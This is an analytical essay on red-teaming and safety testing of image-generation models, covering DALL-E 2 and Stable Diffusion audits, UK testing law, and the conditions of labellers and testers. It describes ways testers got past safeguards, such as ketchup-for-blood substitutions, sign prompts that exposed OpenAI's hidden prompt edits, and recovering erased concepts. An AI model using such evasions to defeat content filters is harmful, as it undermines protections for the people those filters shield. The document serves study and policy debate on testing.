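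Ketchup had already got past DALL-E 2's filter as a substitute for blood, and participants found many more substitutes, including red wine, jam, fruit punch, paint and red confetti. A prompt for a horse sleeping in ketchup produced what looked like a dead horse in blood. Horses and ketchup are both harmless, and a filter that blocked the combination would need to cover thousands of others.

Quaye and colleagues also compared people's judgements with the results of automatic safety checks. Of the pictures that people considered harmful, the checks had labelled 14% as safe. This share would probably be smaller in ordinary use, since participants were deliberately looking for difficult cases.

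The contest was open worldwide but did not attract a representative sample of the world's population. The organisers did not ask participants where they lived, so they roughly estimated this from the locations of visitors to the website. About 58% of visitors were in North America, 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe and 7% in Latin America, and hardly any were in Africa or Oceania. The organisers had mainly sought out academics, and held six hackathons at colleges including Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. They acknowledged that the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants, so they might have rejected real harms that only somebody from the affected culture would recognise.

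Later rounds brought the total to 6,105 prompts. According to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), only 3,748 were left after removing duplicates, and prompts that led to sexual pictures were eight times as common as those that led to hateful ones. Some of the repetition could be harmless, such as one person submitting the same prompt with several pictures. But the imbalance fits the worry that testers concentrate on similar things. Sexual pictures may also be easier to get from innocent-looking prompts than hateful pictures are.

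*From Seed to Harvest* tried to cover more places by choosing 250 prompts for each of four types of harm and having AI write variations. The new prompts mentioned 535 different places, compared with 58 in the originals, and succeeded about as often. This is a cheap way to widen the range of tests, but an AI-written prompt can mention Lagos without reflecting what would offend people there, so the method does not replace testers who live there.

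### Tests of newer models

Most of the best-known audits examined models that are now several years old. Li, Shi and colleagues published one of the larger recent audits, *T2ISafety*, in January 2025. They collected about 70,000 prompts and used 68,000 pictures labeled by people to train a program that could judge many more. They then tested 12 prominent diffusion models and found that problems with racial fairness persisted, that the models still tended to produce toxic content, and that they varied widely in how well they protected privacy.

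In the prominent outside tests of 2026, Reuters, AI Forensics and others checked only whether a service would produce a sexual picture of someone without their consent. Small tests like these can prove that a safeguard fails, because a few clear failures are enough. But they reveal little about stereotypes, which auditors have to measure over many pictures.

OpenAI's system cards give the most detailed safety figures for the ChatGPT Images models. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests behind those figures with the filters switched off, so they have to trust the company's account of how much its filters catch.

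### Tests that the public may not run

Having more outside testers hardly helps to check whether a model will produce sexual abuse images of children, the most serious kind of picture, because the test itself is illegal. In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or share such images, including AI-generated ones. A tester who shows that the safeguards failed by getting a model to produce one has therefore committed a crime.

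Testers can often avoid the equivalent problem with pictures of adults by using an AI-generated person, as AI Forensics did. This would not work for children, because British law covers realistic pictures of children who do not exist, as well as some drawings.

Even an ordinary audit can produce pictures that are close to illegal. Bird and colleagues report that Wolfe and colleagues tested how models depicted children of different ages. For prompts mentioning girls as young as 12, more than 30% of a Stable Diffusion model's pictures were sexualised. For boys, the share was no higher than 11% at any age for either of the two models tested. Sexualised pictures are not necessarily illegal, but researchers who ask for harmless pictures of children cannot be sure what a model will return.

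The restriction affects companies too. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a British Home Office minister, explained that companies were legally blocked from testing whether a model could make such pictures, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. They therefore could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

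The government's solution is to authorise particular testers. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), they come from the technology industry and child protection charities. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate pictures made without consent. Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* quotes Kerry Smith, chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Smith said the change "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release.

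The need is growing. IWF (2026) reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

The scheme became law in the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet published in May, describes a power for a minister to permit relevant organisations to test, but the Act does not itself authorise anybody to do so. The minister must first make regulations, and it is unclear whether any were in place by December 2026. Until they are, companies and charities face much the same legal risk as before.

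The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also includes the offence aimed at models designed to produce abuse images. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act takes effect, but that date applies only to parts of it. In late August, the Act's official text still listed the offence as awaiting a start date.

Once in force, the offence could affect one of the main uses of deeper access, which is testing how easily criminals could adapt an open-weight model. The most direct test is to fine-tune the model, but the offence includes adapting a program to produce these images, so the tester would be making what the law forbids. The Act has defences for Ofcom, the intelligence agencies and people working to prevent or investigate crime. An independent researcher might be able to use the crime-prevention defence but would have to prove it in court, a risk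 few would want to take.

Open release therefore adds very few people who can lawfully run these tests, and it also gives criminals the same model. It would make authorised testers' work easier in one respect, because a charity could download the weights and examine them without the developer's help. To test a hosted model properly, the charity would need the company's cooperation, since an automated system might otherwise close its account after the first few prompts.

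## Whether reported flaws get fixed

After testers find a flaw, someone has to be able to repair it, and the repair has to reach the model's users. Both depend on how the developer released the model.

| Release | Who can act on a report | Whom a repair reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Only the developer | Its own staff, and the public if it later releases the model |
| Hosted | Only the developer | Every user at once |
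| Open-weight | The developer and anyone else with the weights | People who choose to install it |

### The words OpenAI added to prompts

The red team had reported DALL-E 2's stereotypes before the preview began on 6 April 2022, and early users flagged more. On 18 July, just over three months after the preview began, OpenAI announced a repair "at the system level", which left the model unchanged. It applied to prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without giving a race or gender, and was meant to make the people in the pictures more varied. OpenAI did not explain how it worked.

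OpenAI's evidence was an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not publish how often users said this before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If the share rose twelvefold, it must have started at 8.3% or less, because it cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 8% to 96% would fit the claim, but so would a rise from 1% to 12%, which would leave most pictures as uniform as before.

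OpenAI was apparently adding words to the end of some prompts, and outsiders soon worked this out because the model drew those words on signs. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK".

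An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'*, 2022) that the company added a race and gender to underspecified prompts "with weights based on the world's population". Testers had discovered this hidden mechanism using only the website. But they relied on a kind of prompt that happened to make the added words visible, and they could not find out how often OpenAI added them. OpenAI refused to give New Scientist access to run its own tests.

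Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the repair "a sticking plaster". Offert and Phan argued that OpenAI had corrected the user instead of the model. They are right about the cause, but someone who asks for a firefighter sees only the picture, and adding a word to the prompt can change it. A more practical weakness is that the repair covered only some prompts. For example, it did not correct the ableist stereotypes that Bianchi and colleagues found.

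Even for occupations, the repair seems to have worked poorly. *Stable Bias* reports that prompts such as "CEO" still produced white men 97% of the time, though they are a small minority of the world's population. That result would be very unlikely if OpenAI had been adding demographic words to every such prompt in proportion to the world's population. It may have added them to only a few prompts, or to none in the version that the auditors used.

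### Filtering and reweighting the training data

OpenAI had also tried to prevent problems before launch by filtering the model's training data. In a 2022 post, it described using classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from a training set of hundreds of millions. It set the classifiers strictly because it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

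To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy made fewer explicit pictures but was more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew mostly men, and the filtered copy drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased.

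It then counted words in the captions. Filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. If the full data had 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, cuts at those rates would leave 860 of women and 940 of men, lowering women's share from 50% to 47.8%.

Reweighting corrects this by making some pictures count for more in training. In the example, each picture of a woman would need about 1.093 times the weight of a picture of a man:

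860 × 1.093 ≈ 940

In practice, OpenAI did not choose the categories by hand. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full data or the filtered data, having shown it equal numbers of both. The weight of each picture was

weight = P(full data | picture) ÷ P(filtered data | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the full data, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A high weight means that the filters removed many similar pictures, so the remaining ones count for more to make up for the loss. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would respond to broad categories rather than just relearn the original filters.

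With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. The retrained model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found.

This was a good repair for a narrow problem. It removed the bias that filtering had added, but not the unfiltered model's existing bias towards men as chief executives, which OpenAI left for later work. Word counts are also a crude check. In the example, women's overall share falls by only about two percentage points, yet in OpenAI's test the filtered model almost stopped drawing women as chief executives.

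For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual pictures. This let it train on more data and reduced the bias against generating women.

OpenAI had more success stopping its models from copying training pictures. When it gave a model 50,000 prompts from the training data, it found a few hundred copies. Almost all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data, such as the same clock showing different times. OpenAI removed almost a quarter of the data as duplicates and trained another model. The same 50,000 prompts then produced no copies, and human raters slightly preferred the new model's pictures. Copying is easier to fix than bias partly because everyone can agree that there should be no copies.

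### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI made its own fixes in a new model. It announced in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* (November 2022) that it had filtered adult content out of the training data.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote on Discord that "you can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual content). The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the NSFW images were removed to prevent the model from combining the two to make child abuse images.

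Stability AI filtered the dataset with a detector that scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. The model card, which Microsoft reproduces, gives 0.1 as the cut-off, so the filter removed many pictures that were probably harmless by the detector's own scores. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filtering had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder for users to generate good pictures of people.

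Stability AI released version 2.1 about two weeks after 2.0, having trained it further with a cut-off of 0.98. It learned about the side effect from its users, whereas OpenAI had found a similar one before launch by comparing two models. Public feedback led to a quick repair in this case, but users may also object to a safety measure, and many of these complaints were about the safeguard itself. Creative Bloq quoted a Reddit user who said the company had "nerfed" the model, and others called the change censorship.

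Users also noticed that prompts containing "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer reproduced the popular game artist's style. Some suspected that Stability AI had removed artists' work. Mostaque said it had not, and attributed the change to the new text encoder. OpenAI had trained the old encoder on data that Stability AI could not see.

Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune sexual content back into the model. He also said that adding material to a trained model was much easier than removing it, which was OpenAI's reason for filtering strictly. This favours the developer of a hosted model, who alone decides what to add, but anyone can undo the filtering when the weights are open. The group Unstable Diffusion was already planning to raise money for models without restrictions.

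#### How long version 1.5 stayed in use

Many people kept using version 1.5 after version 2.0 came out. Two years later, in November 2024, a Partnership on AI (2024) case study on the child-protection charity Thorn reported that version 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders who sexually abuse children.

Version 1.5 had many users, most of whom had other purposes. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 1.1 million for the much newer Flux.1-Dev. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that version 1.5 was the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai. This is better evidence of human interest than a download count, because somebody has to make a LoRA, although the total includes old ones.

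Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face's download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Among models posted between August 2024 and August 2025, two re-uploads of version 1.5 accounted for 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads, together more than DeepSeek-R1, the language model at the top of the list with 2.8%.

These figures probably overstate how many people were using the model. Longpre and colleagues warn that automated software repeatedly downloads old models that nobody is really using. They corrected for this by counting downloads only during a model's first year on the site. But version 1.5 had new pages after Runway deleted the original page, so the correction treated the 2022 model as new.

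Comfy-Org, which hosts one of the re-uploads, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the model as several generations out of date and available for purposes such as testing. Stability AI's pages for versions 2 and 2.1 later disappeared from Hugging Face too, so people who wanted the filtered models had to look for unofficial copies.

### Repairs by outsiders

People who hold the weights can also make repairs that the developer has not made. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues (2023) changed how Stable Diffusion removes noise, without further training. At each step, their method steers the picture towards the prompt and away from a written description of unwanted content, such as nudity or violence. They tested it on real users' prompts and reported that it suppressed inappropriate parts of pictures without reducing overall quality. A company that builds an app on Stable Diffusion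 can add this protection, but someone who wants to generate that content can leave it out.

Concept erasure changes the weights themselves. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota and colleagues started from the difference between what a model predicts with a concept's name in the prompt and what it predicts with no prompt. This difference shows how the name steers the picture. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to steer the other way:

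new prediction = prediction without prompt − η × (prediction with name − prediction without prompt)

Here η sets how strongly the copy avoids the concept. The researchers reported that their method removed sexually explicit content about as well as *Safe Latent Diffusion* or training on filtered data. Fine-tuning also costs far less than training a new model.

Erasure is less thorough than it sounds. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham and colleagues tested several methods by searching for strings of numbers that would bring back an erased concept when fed to the model in place of ordinary text. They recovered concepts from models treated with every method, without altering the weights. The models could still make the pictures but no longer linked them to their names. Erasure is therefore useful against accidental or casual misuse but much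 weaker against a skilled attacker, who can in any case download the original model.

Some repairs don't require the weights. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) describes having a language model rewrite prompts before they reach the image model, which removed most of the occupational bias. But image models responded differently to the same rewritten prompts, and SDXL exaggerated the bodies of human models described as plus-sized.

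*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that such changes can also overcorrect. With prompts written to reduce bias, DALL-E 3 drew only women as chief executives and software engineers. Grok's image model often did the same, while Flux changed less.

The right target for these repairs is not obvious. OpenAI used the world's population, which would make women about half of the construction workers in its pictures, compared with 4% in the US workforce. A model that matched the workforce would be accurate but still repeat the stereotype, so an auditor who prefers one target may count a repair aimed at the other as a flaw.

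### Whether stereotyping has fallen

Bird and colleagues warned that neither staged nor open release helps much if the data and the model stay biased. In the clearest recent test, *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, then used software to classify each person as a man or a woman.

| Model | Pictures showing men | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce | Average distance from an even split |
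|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 31.5 points |
| SDXL (2023) | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 29.1 points |

Years of public criticism did not produce steady progress. SDXL was worse than the models before it, and version 3 was better on two of the three measures. On the third, it was no better than version 1.5, because much of its improvement came from drawing more women in jobs that women mostly do. The share of teachers drawn as men fell from 76–83% in the earlier models to 45%, while the share of pilots drawn as men rose from 80–88% to 98%. The share of people whom the software classified as white also rose, from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3.

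The software agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures, so classification errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large. But Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 pixels across, half the width the two newer models were designed for, which may have affected the comparison.

Other tests of open models have found similar patterns. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that Flux-1 drew men in 98% of pictures of high-income jobs and 79% of pictures of low-income ones. The most encouraging result is from Vice, Akhtar and colleagues' *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), which found that general-purpose models became less biased between 2022 and 2024. However, the prompts were for everyday objects, and the measure of bias counted such things as an unrequested tree in a picture of an apple, so the result is weak evidence of how models depict people.

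There is less evidence on hosted models. Gupta and Brown also used OpenAI's GPT-image-1 to make 20 pictures of each of five occupations. About 70% showed men, compared with about 84% of the Stable Diffusion pictures of the same jobs. This comparison is rough because the sample is small and the prompt had only one wording, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covers 75 professions and includes the hosted model GPT-image-1. In stereotypically male professions, the share of men in the generated images was about 12 percentage points higher than in labour statistics, so hosting has not eliminated gender bias.

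Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found the opposite bias in DALL-E 3. It favoured women, and in one example all its data scientists were women. The researchers noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts and thought this might explain the bias. If so, a developer that hosts its model can change the results substantially without repairing the model, although here it replaced one imbalance with another. That ability counts against the strongest reading of Bird and colleagues' warning.

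Gupta and Brown could compare four generations of Stable Diffusion on a single home graphics card because the old weights, including those of version 1.5, were still available. Outsiders have to infer any trend across OpenAI's retired models from studies that used different prompts and measures.

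## Who does the testing, and on what terms

Bird and colleagues raise worker exploitation as a concern about open sourcing, but the best-documented case involves people who worked on safeguards for OpenAI, which hosts its products. Bird and colleagues' list of 22 risks also includes psychological harm from "pre-release moderation" (checking harmful material before a launch), but they cite no study of it.

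Four groups do most of the work that makes a release safer.

| Group | What they do | Usual pay | Main risks to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted labellers and moderators | Sort text and pictures so that filters can learn from them; review what filters flag | Wages or a fee per task, sometimes under $2 an hour | Trauma, insecure work, lost bonuses |
| Invited experts | Try to make a model misbehave before launch | Varies; some developers pay a fee | Disturbing pictures, confidentiality agreements |
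| Early-access users | Use an unfinished model and report problems | None, apart from free use | Unpaid work, limits on what they may publish |
| The public | Probe released models and publish what they find | None, apart from an occasional prize | Disturbing pictures without support, closed accounts, legal trouble |

### Labelling for OpenAI in Nairobi

A safety filter learns from examples, many of which people must first read or look at. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of pieces of text to Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with staff in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) investigated the work for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

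About three dozen people labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for ChatGPT. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Most of the workers were in the lowest grade and took home at most $1.44, even with a bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit material. (The comparison is rough, since the workers' figures are after tax and the minimum wage may not be.)

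Sama disputed much of this. It said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits and supervisors. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Some passages were more than 1,000 words long, and a worker would have about two minutes for each passage at 250 per shift, or nearly eight at 70.

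All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. They had a right to counselling, but said the pressure to work faster made sessions rare, and that the sessions didn't help. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. These protections are sensible, but a developer that leaves them to a contractor has to check that the workers get them.

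#### The order for pictures

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent pictures for OpenAI. It delivered a sample of 1,400, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents a picture. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, some were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse, and others showed rape, bestiality, or graphic death and injury.

Sama said that its agreement with OpenAI had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories after work had begun. Sama ended the pilot, cancelled all its other work for OpenAI and dismissed the people who had failed to vet the request. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child abuse and blamed a miscommunication. It said it had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they showed. Neither company explained in its reply how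 the illegal categories got into the instructions.

OpenAI told Perrigo only that the pictures were for making its tools safer. It was then preparing DALL-E 2 and filtered such material out of the model's training data, so a connection is plausible, but Perrigo did not establish one.

The cancellation ended the workers' exposure to this material but cost them money. Most moved to work without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families". Making such work safer is better than abandoning a contract after bad publicity.

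Hosting also creates a continuing need for this kind of work, because somebody has to review the pictures that a developer's system flags. Nobody reviews the pictures that downloaded models make, which spares the reviewers but leaves the people in the pictures without even that protection.

### Unions and lawsuits in Kenya

In May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed Africa's first union of content moderators, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging unfair termination*. One of them, Richard Mathenge, had labelled text for ChatGPT. "We were dealing with serious trauma," he told TIME.

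Two months later, Mathenge and three former colleagues asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). They also wanted the law to treat exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI called the work "challenging" in its response (ITWeb Africa, *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*). Sama told The Standard that it had left content moderation in March 2023 and no longer worked with OpenAI (*Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*).

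The main court cases concern Facebook's former moderators in Nairobi, not the people who labelled text for OpenAI, though Sama employed both groups. The moderators accuse Meta and its contractors of forced labour, human trafficking, unlawful dismissal and harm to their mental health. Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not hear a claim against a foreign company that did not employ them. A labour judge disagreed and held that Meta was the "true employer", partly because the moderators used its software, according to the legal website Conflict of Laws. Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024 (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*).

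Progress since then has been slow. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge ordered a Meta executive and several other witnesses to face cross-examination. The order was a procedural step in a case that began in 2022, and the court had not yet held a full hearing of the claims.

In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November it told creditors that it was liquidating and cited the lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, responded that month by calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi,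 2026) describes the group's complaint that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits keeps its distance. If Sama has little money left, the moderators' chances of compensation will depend largely on whether the court holds Meta responsible. People who test or label for an image developer through a contractor could face the same problem.

Neither the union nor the lawsuits have ended this kind of work. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute project that assesses working conditions, still associates data work with insecure contracts and low wages. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports on Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day in Kenya watching pornography and labelling each frame for an AI data company. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes how moderators lost bonuses for missing automated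 targets, even when the material was hard to judge.

### Harms that fair pay does not prevent

Researchers often hire crowdworkers, people who do small tasks for a fee on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, challenge the common view that decent wages settle the ethical questions. They write about language research, where workers label data, rate a model's output or write new text. Testing an image model involves similar tasks, and the harms they identify carry over:

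- Workers may see material that disturbs or traumatises them. The risk depends on the person as well as the content.
- Answers can reveal a worker's politics, mood or background. Shmueli and colleagues rate this risk highest when workers write their own text, which is what testers do when they invent prompts.
- Workers may not be anonymous. Amazon used the same identifier for a person's Mechanical Turk account and other Amazon pages, so searching for it could lead to product reviews and then to a name.
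- Some workers are poor or otherwise vulnerable, and a researcher cannot easily confirm that they are adults.
- Points and daily goals can encourage compulsive work.

A contest like Adversarial Nibbler could collect quite personal information, because somebody who knows exactly which picture would insult a small religious community probably has some connection to that community.

Ethics boards at American universities review research on people, but the federal rule behind them predates crowdwork. It protects a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. If a worker labels a picture as offensive, the label is partly about the picture and partly about the worker. A researcher who considers only the picture may conclude that the study has no human subjects and needs no review, however upsetting the pictures are. The rule also generally doesn't cover research that companies do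 for themselves, which includes most testing before a commercial launch.

Shmueli and colleagues searched the papers from three leading language-research conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 122 (17%) mentioned pay, and 14 (2%) mentioned an ethics review or an exemption from one. Some researchers may have had a review without mentioning it, but judging by these numbers, few considered it important.

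Asking a review board does not guarantee scrutiny. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board confirmed that building language datasets with crowdworkers was exempt from its oversight. Shmueli and colleagues expect most such tasks to qualify for an exemption, but insist that the board must decide. They also worry that requiring full approval for every task would put university researchers at a disadvantage against companies. They advise researchers to assess the risks to workers whether or not they are required to.

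*Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) reports that crowdworkers often earn less than $2 an hour, and even less once unpaid tasks such as looking for work are counted. It also reports that they have no effective way to complain about an employer.

### The protest over Sora

People with early access to a model usually have no employment contract, and they can help the developer just by making pictures, as users did in the DALL-E 3 trial.

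In November 2024, a group of artists publicly objected to this kind of arrangement. OpenAI had given about 300 artists and filmmakers early access to Sora, its text-to-video generator. On 26 November, some of them put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos through their access.

Their open letter accused OpenAI of using hundreds of artists for unpaid bug testing and feedback while investors valued the company at $150 billion. A few artints chosen by competition would have their films screened, which the group considered far too little in return. The group also complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it, so the programme served publicity more than criticism. The group said it did not oppose the use of AI in art.

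OpenAI suspended early access for everyone within about three hours. It replied that taking part was voluntary, with "no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool", and that artists in the trial had helped it choose features and safeguards.

This is a good answer to any suggestion that the artists had to work, but it also confirms that OpenAI got something valuable from them. Free use of an expensive tool is a form of compensation, and it may have been fair for an artist who wanted to experiment. The approval rule is harder to defend, because testers who need the developer's permission to show a result cannot freely warn the public about a flaw.

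The artists had shared their access to Sora rather than the model's weights, so OpenAI could stop the leak the same day. Stopping it also shut out the testers who had not joined the protest.

### Whether volunteers are exploited

People who probe an open-weight model in their spare time are not hired to do so. Whether developers exploit them depends on what "exploit" means. On a common philosophical definition, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even if the person agrees and benefits.

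Developers arguably exploit volunteers. Stability AI did not pay the users whose complaints helped it improve Stable Diffusion 2.0, although it had raised $101 million from investors in October 2022. A developer that relies on the public to find flaws can also spend less on its own testing. Volunteers who look for harmful pictures have to see them, often at home and with no counsellor or colleague to talk to.

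Some volunteers may also feel that they have to document a model's degrading depictions of people like them because nobody else will. The non-cisgender participants in *Stereotypes and Smut* wanted their communities to have a role in improving the models, but that would be another burden if developers expected them to do the work unpaid.

Volunteers who test openly released models choose what to test, can stop whenever they like, and have no set target such as 250 passages a shift. They can publish their results without the developer's approval, and both the weights and many of the repairs are available to everyone. A researcher who improves Stable Diffusion's safeguards helps Stability AI, but also its competitors and anyone who builds on the model. Volunteers often gain skills, a publication or a better tool for their own work.

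On balance, most volunteer testing of open models is not seriously exploitative. Volunteers have far more control than the workers in Nairobi had, and more freedom to publish than the artists testing Sora. The charge of exploitation is stronger when a company plans its release around free labour, especially if it asks people to look for disturbing pictures or asks the groups its model harms to test it. The company could reasonably pay testers in those cases. Relying on volunteers also favours people with free time and a good graphics card.

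### The health of red-teamers, and what might help

Red-teamers have to think of harmful requests themselves, whereas content moderators see material that other people have made. Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing the part of an abuser carries its own psychological risks and that employers should treat these as a workplace safety issue. They look for remedies in jobs with similar demands. Actors, for example, have routines for stepping out of a role, and conflict photographers have ways of coping with what they witness.

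Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, make a related case for studying who does this work and how it affects them. They warn against repeating companies' mistakes in content moderation. Both papers rely mainly on comparisons with other occupations. These comparisons give good reasons to expect harm, but neither paper measures how many red-teamers become ill or how testing pictures compares with testing text.

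Paying testers is the simplest remedy. When OpenAI set up a network of outside red-teamers in September 2023, it promised to pay members for each project, though many projects would require confidentiality. Hourly pay is fairer to testers than pay by result, because a careful search that finds nothing is still useful.

Bounty programmes pay testers by result. In 2023, the social media company Snap tried bounties on its image generators with HackerOne, a firm that organises rewards for security researchers. Snap described pictures its tools should refuse to make and offered money to anyone who could get the tools to produce them. Bounties work better for a clearly defined failure, such as a specific kind of violent picture, than for stereotypes. OpenAI's general bounty programme, launched the same year, paid for security bugs but not for prompts that got a model to break its content rules.

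Other remedies reduce what people have to see. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested several ways of blurring pictures for moderators, who could reveal parts when necessary. The best designs reduced emotional impact without making moderators slower or less accurate. Image developers can also have software judge the worst results, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Images 2.0, though somebody still has to check the software.

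Counselling helps only if people have time to use it. The accounts from Nairobi suggest that a contract should set aside paid time for it, limit daily exposure and let workers refuse a category of material without losing money. A low-paid worker there who asked for different work stood to lose the bonus for explicit content, about $70 a month. Developers of image models have published very little about whether such protections work for their testers.

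#### Legal protection

Outside testers also need protection from the companies they test. In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Southen and Gary Marcus reported in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that Midjourney banned Southen without refunding the subscription, and did so again when Southen opened a new account. The tests had revealed the kind of copying that Bird and colleagues wanted the public to find.

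*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for doing so. The promise about suspensions is harder to keep, because an abuser can claim to be a researcher. The paper therefore suggests that independent bodies, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies, or that developers could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

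Governments have done less. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to exempt this research from the law against bypassing technical locks because it found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of their platforms. Britain plans to permit testing for child abuse images, which is a narrower step but addresses a risk of prosecution that no company can remove by promising not to sue.

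Open weights solve part of the problem, because a developer cannot ban someone who runs the model on their own computer. Southen could have tested Stable Diffusion for copying without risking a ban, though the licence and criminal law would still have applied.

### Artists' loss of work

Better terms for testers would not help illustrators who lose commissions. Bird and colleagues concede that neither release strategy fully addresses this problem. They give the examples of a game company that generates its pictures instead of hiring a team of artists, and Marvel's use of AI images in a credits sequence. They note that artists may feel forced to use the models to stay competitive, but they do not estimate how much work artists have lost.

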